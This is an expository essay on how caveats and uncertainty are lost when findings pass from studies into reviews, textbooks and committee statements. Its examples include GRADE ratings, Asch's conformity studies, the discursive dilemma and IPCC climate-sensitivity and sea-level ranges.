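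The model applies to modest claims that a field settles after a dozen or two studies. Nissen and colleagues exclude conclusions such as "smoking causes cancer", which rest on far more research and have survived well-funded attempts to refute them.

### A certainty rating for each finding

Reviewers can't publish other people's missing trials, but they can tell readers how far to trust what remains. In medicine they mostly use GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Reviewers rate each finding separately. Evidence from randomized trials normally starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies at "low". *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five reasons to lower the rating:

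- Risk of bias: the studies had flaws in their design, conduct or reporting.
- Imprecision: there were too few patients to pin down the effect.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree.
- Indirectness: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- Publication bias: some results are probably missing.

Reviewers can also raise a rating, for example if the effect is very large or if higher doses produce larger effects.

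*Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* (2026) sets out the standard wording for each of the four levels. The meanings below follow *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders* (2026).

| Rating | Meaning | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate | The treatment reduces the risk |
| Moderate | It is probably close, but may differ substantially | The treatment probably reduces the risk |
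| Low | It may differ substantially | The treatment may reduce the risk |
| Very low | It probably differs substantially | The effects are very uncertain |

The finding that the older antidepressants relieve depression, with an effect of 0.41, comes from randomized trials, so its GRADE rating would start at high. Reviewers who had only the journal articles and saw nothing wrong in the funnel plots might have kept that rating and written that the drugs "reduce symptoms". Reviewers who had also seen the FDA's records would lower the rating one level for the missing trials and perhaps another for the switched outcomes, and would write that the drugs "may reduce symptoms". If they then replaced the published numbers with the FDA's, both objections would disappear and the rating could return to high, but for an effect of 0.31. A GRADE rating therefore covers only the problems that reviewers know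 about. It also applies only to a particular question; these trials tested short-term treatment, so reviewers should lower the rating for indirectness when a patient might take the drug for years.

The certainty rating is easy to lose when another author quotes the finding. In the standard wording, "probably" marks moderate certainty, "may" marks low certainty, and high certainty has neither word. Someone who doesn't know the system could take either word for politeness and cut it. The counts of hedges in citing sentences showed that "may" becomes rarer as a paper becomes better known.

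*PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, which advises reviewers on what to report, recommends stating the certainty of the evidence wherever results appear, including in the abstract and conclusions. It suggests opening a sentence with "Moderate-certainty evidence (downgraded for bias) indicates that". This is clumsier than "probably", but it gives the reason for the doubt, and an author would be less likely to delete it without noticing. An experiment could test this by giving writers the same finding in one wording or the other and asking them to summarize it.

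Many reviews have no certainty rating to quote. Siedler, Tangri and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty of evidence assessment in high‐impact medical journals*, examined 1,023 systematic reviews published in leading journals from 2013 to early 2024. Reviewers had rated the certainty of the evidence in only a third of them, though the share rose from 12.5 percent in 2014 to 54.3 percent in 2022. Those who used standard GRADE explicitly considered the risk of bias in 91 percent of their reviews, but mentioned publication bias, the problem that had distorted the antidepressant literature, in only 62 percent.

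Certainty ratings are even rarer in public health, where *Characteristics of the sources, evaluation, and grading of the certainty of evidence* (2023) found them in 6.6 percent of systematic reviews. Reviewers had rated 111 findings with GRADE, 73 of them as low or very low certainty. An author who repeats one of the 111 without its rating is therefore more likely to omit "may" or "very uncertain" than the "probably" that marks moderate certainty.

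## What textbooks leave out

Most people who study a science learn it from textbooks and never read its reviews or the papers behind them. Future specialists also rely on textbooks for years before they open a journal. Fleck thought that textbook authors turned one researcher's judgment into a proven fact. They can do this by dropping a caveat. They can also report the opposite of what researchers found, or simplify a field's history so that the current view looks inevitable.

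### Kuhn on rewritten history

Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), argued that textbooks hide the fact that scientists ever had to choose between theories. Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian, used "revolution" for a change of theory deep enough to change which questions scientists ask and which answers they accept. He argued as follows:

1. Scientists and laypeople alike learn most of what they know about a science from textbooks, or from popular and philosophical books modeled on them.
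2. Textbook authors teach the current theory, with its vocabulary, standard problems and accepted data. When a revolution changes these, authors have to rewrite the books.
3. The new books contain only a little history, and their authors select the parts of older work that look like contributions to today's problems.
4. Past scientists therefore seem to have worked on the same problems by the same standards, each adding a brick to one building.
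5. Readers who know only this history can't tell that an earlier theory had questions of its own, or that scientists gave it up for the present one.

Chemistry textbooks usually credit Robert Boyle with defining a chemical element. Boyle did write a definition close to the modern one in the seventeenth century, but he presented it as a paraphrase of a traditional idea and brought it up to argue that elements don't exist. Kuhn considered the mistake trivial. He cared more about the impression it gives students, that scientists invent concepts one at a time and then keep them.

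Kuhn thought that teaching results one by one was "unexceptionable" as pedagogy, and that textbook authors even had good reasons to mislead students about the past. He did not want them to put the missing history back. Physics students who skip the abandoned theories reach research sooner and are well prepared to solve problems within the accepted theory, but less prepared to find a new approach if that theory runs into trouble.

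The tidied history is a loss for readers who want to know how likely today's theory is to last, because it leaves out evidence that earlier theories also looked secure. A student who wants to balance a chemical equation loses nothing by believing the story about Boyle.

Historians and philosophers have disputed Kuhn's premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) describes as controversial whether any revolution in Kuhn's strict sense has happened, though it says most analysts accept that science has gone through some kind of transformation. If old theories mostly developed gradually into new ones, a cumulative history leaves out less than Kuhn thought. Historians of textbooks also object that textbook authors do more than record what researchers decided elsewhere. Dmitri Mendeleev, for example, worked out his periodic table in 1869 while organizing a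 chemistry textbook.

Kuhn's evidence was a handful of examples, and some of the best did not come from textbooks. Isaac Newton credited Galileo with a law about the force of gravity, although Galileo rarely mentioned forces when he discussed falling bodies. John Dalton gave three incompatible accounts of how he arrived at his atomic theory, and all three make him seem interested in the right chemical problems from early on. These cases show that scientists rewrite the past, but they don't show how often textbook authors do.

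### How text passes from book to book

Textbook authors can't be experts on everything they cover, and they can save time by looking at how earlier authors covered it. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould noticed that book after book compared the early horse *Hyracotherium* to a fox terrier in size. In his 1988 essay *The Case of the Creeping Fox Terrier Clone*, he traced the comparison to a 1904 magazine article by Henry Fairfield Osborn. Many later authors must have copied it, directly or indirectly, because they could have chosen plenty of other animals and few of their readers knew how big a fox terrier was.

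Picturing the wrong dog does no harm, but authors who copied the comparison without checking it may have copied more important things in the same way. Diane Paul described a serious case in *The Nine Lives of Discredited Data* (1987). The British psychologist Cyril Burt had published data on identical twins raised apart that seemed to show that intelligence is largely inherited. Joseph (2022) recounts in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart* that suspicions of fraud discredited Burt's study in the 1970s, and that researchers studying separated twins stopped using it.

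Paul found that Burt's numbers remained in genetics textbooks after the scandal. Some authors reprinted a 1963 summary that combined the results of many studies of relatives, including Burt's. An author could know about the scandal and still print his data without realizing it. To remove the data, an author would have had to go back to the studies behind the summary.

Copying also preserves stories about a field's origins. PsyPost's *Taking another look at the roots of social psychology* (2012) reports that generations of students have read the mistaken claim that Norman Triplett did the first social psychology experiment, on children winding fishing reels. The article also wrongly dates the experiment to 1889; Triplett published it in 1898.

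### Asch's independent majority

Copied errors show how a mistake spreads, but not how many textbook authors make it. To count those authors, researchers have compared a set of textbooks with one well-known study, often Solomon Asch's early 1950s work on group pressure.

Each of Asch's 123 participants joined a group and had to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Everyone else in the group was working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants gave wrong answers in 36.8 percent of those rounds. People who judged the same lines without hearing others' answers were wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Only six participants went along with the group in all 12 rounds, 29 never did, and just over half were right in at least nine of the 12.

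Group pressure had a large effect in Asch's experiments, but most answers were still correct. Asch wrote that "the facts that were being judged were, under the circumstances, the most decisive".

In 1990, Ronald Friend, Yvonne Rafferty and Dana Bramel published a survey of how textbooks from the 1950s to the 1980s had described this work. *The truth about our norm core* (Harford, 2015) reports that the textbooks typically emphasized conformity, and that Friend later found the emphasis had become stronger. *Textbook coverage of this classic social psychology study has become increasingly biased* (Jarrett, 2015) describes a newer survey, in which Richard Griggs of the University of Florida examined 20 introductory psychology textbooks. The table shows how many of them included each result.

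| Asch's result | Textbooks, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 37% of answers went along with the group | 14 |
| 63% of answers went against it | 1 |
| 75% of participants went along at least once | 16 |
| 95% of participants held out at least once | 0 |

The first omission is mild, since anyone who reads that 37 percent of answers followed the group can work out that 63 percent did not. But the 75 percent figure is misleading by itself. Suppose every participant had a one in nine chance of giving in on each round. After 12 rounds, about 76 percent would have given in at least once, although 89 percent of all answers would have been right. A student who knows only that three-quarters of people conformed can't tell this weak pressure from the much stronger pressure that Asch found.

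Only three of the 20 books mentioned studies that criticized the usual interpretation. One mentioned Asch's interviews, in which many participants said they agreed with the group out of awkwardness, even though they were sure it was wrong. Griggs found much the same pattern in social psychology textbooks.

Calling Asch's studies "conformity experiments" is still defensible, because the group raised the error rate from almost nothing to more than a third. The effect is real, but textbooks left out its limits. Only looser retellings reverse the finding, such as the popular belief that people always choose social convenience over the truth. Harford, an economist and journalist, admitted that he had often used Asch's work in speeches to show how easily groupthink silences dissent.

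### Criticism that students don't see

Textbooks also leave out objections to a study's method. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and assigned volunteers to be guards or prisoners. Some guards humiliated the prisoners, and the study is usually taught as evidence that the situation made ordinary people cruel. But when Zimbardo briefed the guards beforehand, he said of the prisoners, "we're going to take away their individuality", so the cruel guards may have been doing what they thought he wanted. Two-thirds of the guards also refrained from sadism.

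*Coverage of the Stanford Prison Experiment in Introductory Psychology Textbooks* (2014), another of Griggs's surveys, covered 13 books, 11 of which discussed the experiment. According to PsyPost, five of those 11 contained no criticism of it and the other six contained very little. Bartels (2015), in *The Stanford prison experiment in introductory psychology textbooks*, examined 14 books and also found minimal coverage of the experiment's problems.

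Griggs suggested that textbook authors might lack space, not know about the criticism, or accept Zimbardo's replies to it. Stanley Milgram's work has been treated similarly. He found in the 1960s that many people would give a stranger what seemed to be dangerous electric shocks when an experimenter told them to. Griggs and Whitehead (2015), in *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments*, found that social psychology textbooks left out the recent criticism. Lack of space is a poor explanation here, because authors now give Milgram more pages than they used to, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. Griggs and Whitehead wondered whether social psychologists wanted to protect one of their field's classics. Authors may also think caveats would spoil a good story.

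These surveys don't measure how reliable a typical textbook page is. Researchers chose the studies by Asch, Zimbardo and Milgram because they already suspected that textbooks described them badly.

### Confident wording

Reber, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies for Teaching Critical Thinking about Replication*, used a more representative sample. They took 12 popular introductory psychology textbooks from 2017 and 2018 and listed the 90 studies that at least three of the books cited and that other researchers could in principle repeat. They picked 30 of these at random and collected all 172 passages about them. Two graduate students who did not know the purpose of the research rated each passage.

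Researchers judged that 81 percent of the textbook passages expressed strong confidence in the finding they described. Only 17 passages (10 percent) stated whether anyone had repeated the study to check its result, and another 22 hinted at it. One confidently worded passage, about a 1959 memory experiment, stated that "when people are prevented from rehearsing, the contents of their working memories quickly ...". Another textbook was more cautious and more specific, stating that the same results "suggest" that people can hold information in short-term memory for about 15 to 20 seconds.

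How confidently authors described a study had little to do with whether anyone had repeated it. Nobody had repeated four of the 30 studies, and the raters found confident wording in 14 of the 20 passages about those four (70 percent), compared with 125 of the 152 passages about the others (82 percent). The difference might be due to the particular four studies rather than the lack of replication. Other researchers had directly repeated a 1966 experiment, but only one of the seven passages about it was confident.

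These ratings are fairly rough. The raters agreed only slightly better than the minimum Reber and colleagues had set, and "confident" covered both factual verbs and generalizations beyond the people studied, so the 81 percent combines how certain the claims were with how broadly they applied. The study appeared in a journal that specializes in anomalies such as precognition, whose contributors have their own reasons to be interested in replication, but that should not have affected raters who did not know the study's purpose.

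The results also don't show how textbooks treat findings that other researchers failed to reproduce, because Reber and colleagues sorted studies by whether anyone had repeated them, not by whether the repeat gave the same result. Eleven of the 12 books explained replication, usually in the first chapter, and six discussed the "replication crisis", psychologists' discovery that many published results could not be reproduced. Several books mentioned a 2015 project in which 64 of 100 studies failed to replicate, but most of those that discussed the crisis played it down. Students could thus learn in the first chapter that an unrepeated result is tentative, but rarely find out which results in later chapters were tentative.

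Textbook passages may be confident because the original papers were, so showing that textbook authors removed hedges requires comparing the two. Ken Hyland's *Talking to Students* (1999) compared extracts from 21 introductory textbooks in microbiology, marketing and applied linguistics with research articles from the same fields, and found that hedges were less common in the textbooks. Some of that difference is justified, since textbooks mostly contain older results that researchers have had time to test. But the confident passages about the four unrepeated studies suggest that testing isn't the whole explanation.

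### Who decides what is accurate?

To count errors rather than omissions, researchers need a standard of what is true. In *What Do Undergraduates Learn About Human Intelligence?* (2018), Warne, Astle and Hill compared the sections on intelligence in 29 introductory psychology textbooks with published summaries that they considered to have wide support among experts. They found at least one inaccuracy in 23 of the books (79.3 percent), according to Utah Valley University's *New UVU Research Examines Inaccuracies in Psychology Textbooks*.

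Warne and colleagues can be criticized for choosing the standard of accuracy themselves in a field where experts disagree. They listed the statements they counted as inaccurate, so readers can judge how much this matters. One was the remark that "measuring intelligence has proved challenging", which many psychologists would accept. Another was that the evidence mostly points to environmental causes for the differences in average scores between racial groups. Warne and colleagues counted this as inaccurate even though many specialists agree with it and the textbook's authors had included the caveat that some researchers argue for a genetic contribution.

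Other items on the list are harder to defend. One textbook includes the story that early IQ tests classified David Wechsler, an immigrant who later designed a famous test, as feebleminded. Wechsler arrived in the United States at age six, in about 1902, before any IQ test existed, so it can't have happened that way, though the story gives students a neat explanation of why he wanted a better test. Warne and colleagues listed it as only "questionably" accurate, so their main figure does not depend on it.

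Textbook explanations of statistics can be judged by a standard that is less open to dispute. *Failing Grade* covers 30 introductory psychology textbooks and reports that 89 percent of those that defined or explained statistical significance did so incorrectly. A result is significant at the 5 percent level if data at least as extreme would turn up no more than 5 percent of the time when there is no real effect. The typical mistake is to tell students that the result has only a 5 percent chance of being a fluke. This drops the assumption that there is no real effect and treats the 5 percent as the probability that there is none.

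Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, 20 of them true, at a 5 percent significance threshold, and detect 60 percent of the true effects. They will get 12 significant results from the true hypotheses and about 4 from the 80 false ones. About a quarter of their significant results will therefore be flukes, even though only 5 percent of the false hypotheses produced a significant result.

These surveys show that textbook authors commonly drop caveats, especially criticism of a method, how strong an effect is and whether anyone has repeated the study. They provide much less evidence that authors reverse findings. None of the surveys counted reversals separately, and clear cases such as Boyle's definition are scattered. Many famous stories contain tidied history, but they aren't a random sample, so we don't know how common it is.

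### Whether newer books are better

Jeffrey Brown and Christopher Ferguson compared 16 introductory psychology textbooks from 2018 with 18 from 2023. They chose 11 topics after asking 393 professors which subjects textbooks covered badly and receiving 34 replies, according to *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates* (Dolan, 2026). The topics included the Stanford prison experiment and the murder of Kitty Genovese, which 38 neighbors supposedly watched without helping. Another was Phineas Gage, a railroad worker who survived an iron rod through the brain. Textbook authors often write that the accident changed his personality permanently, and leave out that he later recovered enough to drive a stagecoach.

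Two raters scored each book's coverage of each topic for bias. Coverage of Genovese and video game violence improved, while coverage of brain plasticity and corporal punishment got worse. Errors remained common overall. According to the abstract, which Stewart-Williams reprints in *Misinformation in Intro Psych Textbooks*, earlier work had found that textbook errors tended to make psychological research look more consistent than it is and to favor politically progressive views.

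The political part of that conclusion needs more support. The Psychologist objected that the topics in a similar earlier analysis were far from random, which weakened the claim that ideology influences coverage. Brown and Ferguson let other professors suggest topics, but still asked only for bad examples. Brown acknowledged that the scores reflect the judgment of just two psychology professors, and the pair already thought that textbook authors covered video game violence poorly.

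Their clearest finding about change was that newer textbooks more often left out a troublesome topic altogether. Reber and colleagues mention textbook authors who deliberately removed studies that had failed to replicate. Some psychologists want a stricter rule for admitting findings. Macmillan Learning's *The Reproductibility Project and Textbook Reporting of Psychological Science* quotes Brent Roberts, who would keep a finding out of textbooks until researchers have confirmed it in a large, direct, preregistered replication. The textbook author who quotes him replies that this rule would exclude first-time discoveries, and even the one-time project that showed how many findings fail to replicate.

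Removing a discredited study from a textbook protects students from believing it. But if the new edition doesn't mention the study, they won't learn that psychologists used to teach it as fact. Kuhn thought textbooks hide this kind of change.

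## Committee consensus and the reasons behind it

A negotiated consensus statement is a text whose wording a committee has agreed on and issues as its members' common view. Unlike a textbook author, who can decide alone what to leave out, committee members have to agree on what to omit, and they often publish only what all of them can accept.

Most scientific consensus forms without a committee. For example, researchers gradually stopped disputing that the hypothalamus releases a hormone that stimulates TSH, and planned their experiments on that assumption. That kind of agreement has no exact date or wording, and outsiders have to infer it from what researchers write and do. A committee's statement has both, which makes it easy to quote. But members sometimes sign a text because the wording is tolerable and the deadline is near, so readers can't tell from the signatures how far the members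 agreed, or whether they had the same reasons.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose three experts must decide whether to recommend a screening test. All three think they should recommend the test only if it reliably finds the disease early and early treatment saves lives.

| | Does the test find the disease early? | Does early treatment save lives? | Recommend screening? |
|---|---|---|---|
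| Ann | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each expert is consistent, the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable.

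The experts will advise against screening if they vote on the recommendation itself, but in favor of it if they vote on the premises and draw the conclusion from the results, even if no one changes their mind.

If the experts publish only their conclusion, that they don't recommend screening, a reader may assume that most of them doubted the test or that most doubted the treatment, when a majority accepted each. The reader also can't tell how easily the advice could change. A convincing trial of early treatment would persuade Ann, and a convincing study of the test would persuade Ben, so either one would reverse the vote. If all three experts had doubted both premises, neither study would be enough by itself, but the published conclusion would be the same.

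If the experts publish only the premises, a reader will naturally conclude that they favor screening, which two of the three oppose. Publishing the vote counts would prevent both mistakes, because two votes for each premise and one for the conclusion are possible only if one expert accepts both premises and the other two accept one each.

A different voting rule won't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

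- It works for any combination of consistent individual views.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It treats every proposition in the same way.
- The group's views are consistent, include everything that follows from them, and settle every question.

The example shows why. If members and propositions count equally, the group's answer on a proposition must depend only on how many people support it. Two people accept "the test works", two accept "the treatment works", and two deny that both work. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts all three statements, which contradict one another. If two are not enough, the group can't deny that both work, so it has to accept that they do, and therefore that each one does, even though each of those statements has only two supporters.

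A committee therefore has to give something up. It can let the chair decide, vote only on the premises, or talk until its members agree enough for the majority answers to be consistent, though this may not happen. It can also leave questions open by publishing only what a large majority accepts. With k questions, requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k for each answer prevents contradictions. Fewer than one member in k rejects any given published answer, so even if every answer has different dissenters, at least one member accepts them all. Since that member's views are consistent, the published answers are too. In the example k is 3, so the experts would have to be unanimous, and they would publish nothing.

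List and Pettit considered only yes-or-no judgments and did not count how often real committees run into the dilemma. The dilemma is milder when members give probabilities. Suppose Ann is 90 percent sure of the test and 20 percent sure of the treatment, Ben is the reverse, and Cara is 90 percent sure of each. If each member treats the premises as independent, their average probability that both hold is 39 percent. Multiplying their average probabilities for the two premises gives 44 percent, which is a different number but no longer the opposite answer.

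### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, publishes some of the most closely negotiated scientific texts. Scientists write long reports on the state of climate research, and a smaller group drafts a Summary for Policymakers from each one. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, while scientists check that the new wording still matches the full report. Delegates spent four days in Paris in early 2007 on the summary of the physical science report. This process makes it hard for governments to disown the text, but it also lets any one of them delay a sentence.

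Uncertainty is expressed on two scales. One is likelihood, the probability that something has happened or will happen, and each likelihood term has a numerical definition.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | More than 99% |
| Very likely | More than 90% |
| Likely | More than 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | Less than 33% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% |
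| Exceptionally unlikely | Less than 1% |

Confidence describes how well founded a finding is. In 2007 the panel also defined it in numbers, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Since 2010 its authors have judged confidence by the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees, on a scale from very low to very high, much as medical reviewers do with GRADE. They can therefore have high confidence that something is unlikely, or low confidence in an estimate because only one model supports it.

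The likelihood terms are less uniform than they appear in the table, because the panel calculates them with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently (Dethier 2023, *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*). Dethier argues that a term like "very likely" expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to some method of scoring that compatibility.

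Readers also have trouble with the definitions. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the 2007 summary. For each sentence, they gave the probability they thought the authors meant and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the panel's definitions at any time.

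Among people who had only the sentences, 3 percent gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90 percent. Having the definitions raised this to only 6 percent. For "likely", the figures were 8 and 16 percent. This is a strict test, since someone who thought "very likely" meant 85 to 95 percent would fail it. The researchers had also rewritten four sentences to balance the terms, and some of these were hard to follow, such as "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". But people's best estimates also tended to be too close to 50 percent.

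Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a larger survey that found the same tendency in all 25 of its samples, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. The response scale may explain some of this, because someone unsure whether a phrase means 95 percent has much more room to guess too low than too high. Even so, people understood the terms better when the numbers appeared in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27 percent of people interpreted the words as the panel intended, and adding the numbers raised this to 40 percent.

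Writers who dropped "may" when citing claims made them sound too certain. Here the panel kept its hedges, but readers took the claims to be less certain than the panel meant. Budescu recommends printing the numbers every time and redefining the terms to match ordinary usage. Definitions based on American usage would have matched about 40 percent of interpretations in British and Australian samples, compared with 26 percent for the panel's own definitions. But redefining the terms would make "likely" mean different things in different reports, which would make the reports harder to compare. Printing the numbers avoids that problem.

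### Forty years of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees

A number can change its meaning from one report to the next. Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a US committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. Carbon Brief's *Why low-end ‘climate sensitivity’ can now be ruled out* (2020) explains that the committee relied largely on the world's first two global climate models, which gave 2 and 4 degrees. Extending those figures by half a degree at each end gives the committee's range.

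The IPCC has since published the same range several times, for different reasons.

| Year | Range (°C) | Best estimate (°C) | Basis or stated meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 (Charney) | 1.5 to 4.5 | About 3 | Mainly two models, with a "probable error" of 1.5 |
| 1990 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 2.5 | Expert judgment; models gave 1.9 to 5.2 |
| 2007 | 2 to 4.5 | About 3 | "Likely", more than 66% |
| 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 | None | "Likely", more than 66% |
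| 2021 | 2.5 to 4 | 3 | "Likely", more than 66% |

In a 1998 study, van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley called the range an "anchoring device". Climate science had changed greatly since 1979, but scientists kept the same numbers and reinterpreted them. The range could describe the spread of model results or the experts' own judgment of where the true value lay. Modelers, officials, and researchers who study the effects of warming could all use it without agreeing on which of these it meant.

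Van der Sluijs and colleagues thought this vagueness was partly useful, because it helped groups with different needs work together. In a later chapter on the IPCC, Lahn discusses their study as an example of a "boundary object", something that different groups share but understand in their own ways. The vagueness was less useful to a reader who wanted to know the chance of more than 4.5 degrees of warming. In strict statistical usage, a probable error leaves a 50 percent chance that the true value is outside the range, although Charney's committee may have used the term loosely. A "likely" range leaves at most 34 percent.

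Alley, Berntsen and colleagues (2007) wrote in the approved *Summary for Policymakers* that a "likely" range for climate sensitivity could be assessed "for the first time". They raised the lower end to 2 degrees, called a value below 1.5 very unlikely, and warned that values well above 4.5 could not be excluded. In 2013 the panel lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5 again. RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists, explains that estimates based on historical warming seemed lower than the others and that nobody could yet account for the difference. Researchers later explained it, mostly by allowing for which parts of the ocean had warmed.

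The panel also gave no best estimate in 2013, and explained in a footnote that the lines of evidence did not agree. When Pearce (2013) discussed this on a University of Nottingham blog, one reader objected that a range alone doesn't show where the true value is most likely to be. A planner would prepare differently for a value that is probably near 2 degrees than for one that is probably near 4.

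The climate scientist Andrew Dessler told Carbon Brief that Charney's range was "way, way too small" for what was known in 1979. By 2013, he said, scientists had learned more about both the climate and their own uncertainty, but the two changes had largely canceled out in the estimated range.

The current range, from 2021, is the panel's narrowest and shows how the two scales work together. The panel judged it very likely that climate sensitivity is between 2 and 5 degrees, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one. A newspaper that reported only "2 to 5 degrees" would leave out the lower confidence in the upper limit, which matters most to people preparing for the worst case.

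### The sea-level table of 2007

Another range from the 2007 summary became well known without its caveat. Alley and colleagues projected that the sea would be 0.18 to 0.59 meters higher in the 2090s than at the end of the twentieth century, across six scenarios for future emissions. The caveat was in the heading above the figures, which read "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

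Ice sheets lose ice by melting at the surface and by flowing into the sea. Glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had recently sped up, and models could not yet reproduce this. The IPCC (2007) assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rate observed from 1993 to 2003. It wrote that its upper projections would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 meters if the flow increased in step with temperature, and that "Larger values cannot be excluded". A figure in the full report also included the possibility that the recent speed-up was temporary, which would lower the projections by about 2 centimeters.

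Many news articles quoted 18 to 59 centimeters without the condition. Some reported that the panel had cut its upper estimate from 88 centimeters in its 2001 report to 59. Stefan Rahmstorf, an ocean scientist who had been in the German delegation in Paris, explained in RealClimate (2007) that this was a mistake because the projections had hardly changed. The older figure included some uncertainty about ice flow in Greenland, which the new report left to the text. The two reports also covered slightly different periods and used different confidence levels.

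The documents suggest that governments strengthened the caveat rather than weakened it. In the draft sent out before the meeting, *Draft Summary for Policymakers*, Alley, Berntsen and colleagues (2006) gave a central estimate and a range for each scenario, and mentioned ice flow only in the next paragraph. They also wrote that the projections were "smaller than" those of 2001. By the time delegates had approved the summary, the condition about ice flow was in the table's heading, and the central estimates and the remark about smaller projections were gone. The two versions don't show who asked for each change, or whether it was made in Paris.

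The approved version was still confusing. Despite the heading, the range for the highest scenario included about 3 centimeters for ice flow at the current rate. The German delegation proposed taking this out and discussing all ice flow in the text, but found no support. Rahmstorf pointed out that the temperatures in the same table allowed for the soil and oceans absorbing less carbon dioxide as they warm, while the sea-level figures beside them did not. He estimated that accounting for this would add roughly 15 centimeters to the top of the range. He had argued for some of these changes himself, so he was not a neutral judge of the result, but the two columns did rest on different assumptions.

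O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why the IPCC authors had given no estimate for the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2001 the panel had judged the ice sheet stable for the coming century and had given a very uncertain figure for its collapse in the longer term. New observations undermined the judgment of stability while the next report was being written. The IPCC authors had to deal with these observations in newly formed writing groups, with the relevant material spread across chapters. Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, reprints O'Reilly and colleagues' conclusion that the later caveat "was overshadowed by the numbers, in the minds of many readers".

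None of the people interviewed mentioned pressure to agree. The scientists wrote in the summary that there was "no consensus" on the size of the effect, and they may have been right not to force one. But their published total included only what they could agree to estimate, and many readers mistook it for the full range, as if the omitted effect were zero. Leaving questions open, as List and Pettit's large-majority rule does, carries this risk.

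The omission didn't matter to someone who only wanted to know whether the sea would rise, but an engineer who took a rise of 59 centimeters as the worst case could have built a sea wall too low.

O'Reilly and colleagues noted that other IPCC authors had published wide ranges when they disagreed, including for climate sensitivity, and thought the ice-sheet authors could have done the same. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues had made a similar argument in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), soon after the report appeared. They wrote that the panel's emphasis on consensus had focused policymakers on the expected outcome, when policymakers also needed to know about extreme possibilities that a consensus "may exclude or downplay".

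### Medical consensus conferences

Doctors have tried to reach consensus much faster. From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health held conferences on disputed medical questions. Each panel was made up of people who had not publicly taken a side. They listened to experts for about two days, drafted a statement, often working late into the night, and presented it on the third day.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that these conferences rarely settled the disputes they were meant to settle. The organizers needed enough evidence for the panel to reach a conclusion, and by then the specialists had usually reached one themselves. In 1994, for example, a panel endorsed antibiotics for stomach ulcers caused by the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, after most researchers in the field had accepted the treatment. On Solomon's account, the panels mainly gave an existing view more authority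 and passed it on to practicing doctors.

That is useful, since doctors can be years behind researchers. But the statement isn't independent support if the panel only repeated what the specialists told it.

Solomon also doubts that discussion reliably improves a group's judgment. Members may give way to a confident colleague or keep quiet about evidence that the others haven't mentioned. This is a problem for groups that try to escape the discursive dilemma by talking until everyone's views line up. Their votes will be consistent, but the result won't show whether Ann changed her mind because of Cara's evidence or because the meeting had run late.

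### Minority statements and published reasons

A committee can let members who disagree publish a minority statement. Similarly, under the IPCC's rules, delegates who can't agree on a report are supposed to explain their differing views and record them on request. Van der Sluijs (2010) argues that the panel's search for consensus has nevertheless given dissent too little exposure, and that it held back open political debate about climate policy in the Netherlands.

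In 1997, a panel at one of the US conferences considered mammograms for women in their forties and produced a well-known minority report. The majority found that the evidence did not justify a single recommendation for all women in this age group, and advised each woman to decide for herself. A minority thought the evidence for screening was stronger. Women making this decision could see that experts who had heard the same evidence disagreed about how much it showed, which they could not have learned from either side's conclusion alone. The political controversy continued. The Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution in favor of screening, and the National Cancer Institute soon recommended it.

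There are good arguments against minority statements. One dissenter's statement can take up as much space as that of ten colleagues who agree, and a journalist may present the two texts as equal sides. Budescu and colleagues noted that some critics of the IPCC already used its stated uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss its findings, and a signed dissent would be easier to use in this way. Members who can write their own statement also have less reason to bargain over the main one. Without that option, they might get a caveat into the text that everyone reads.

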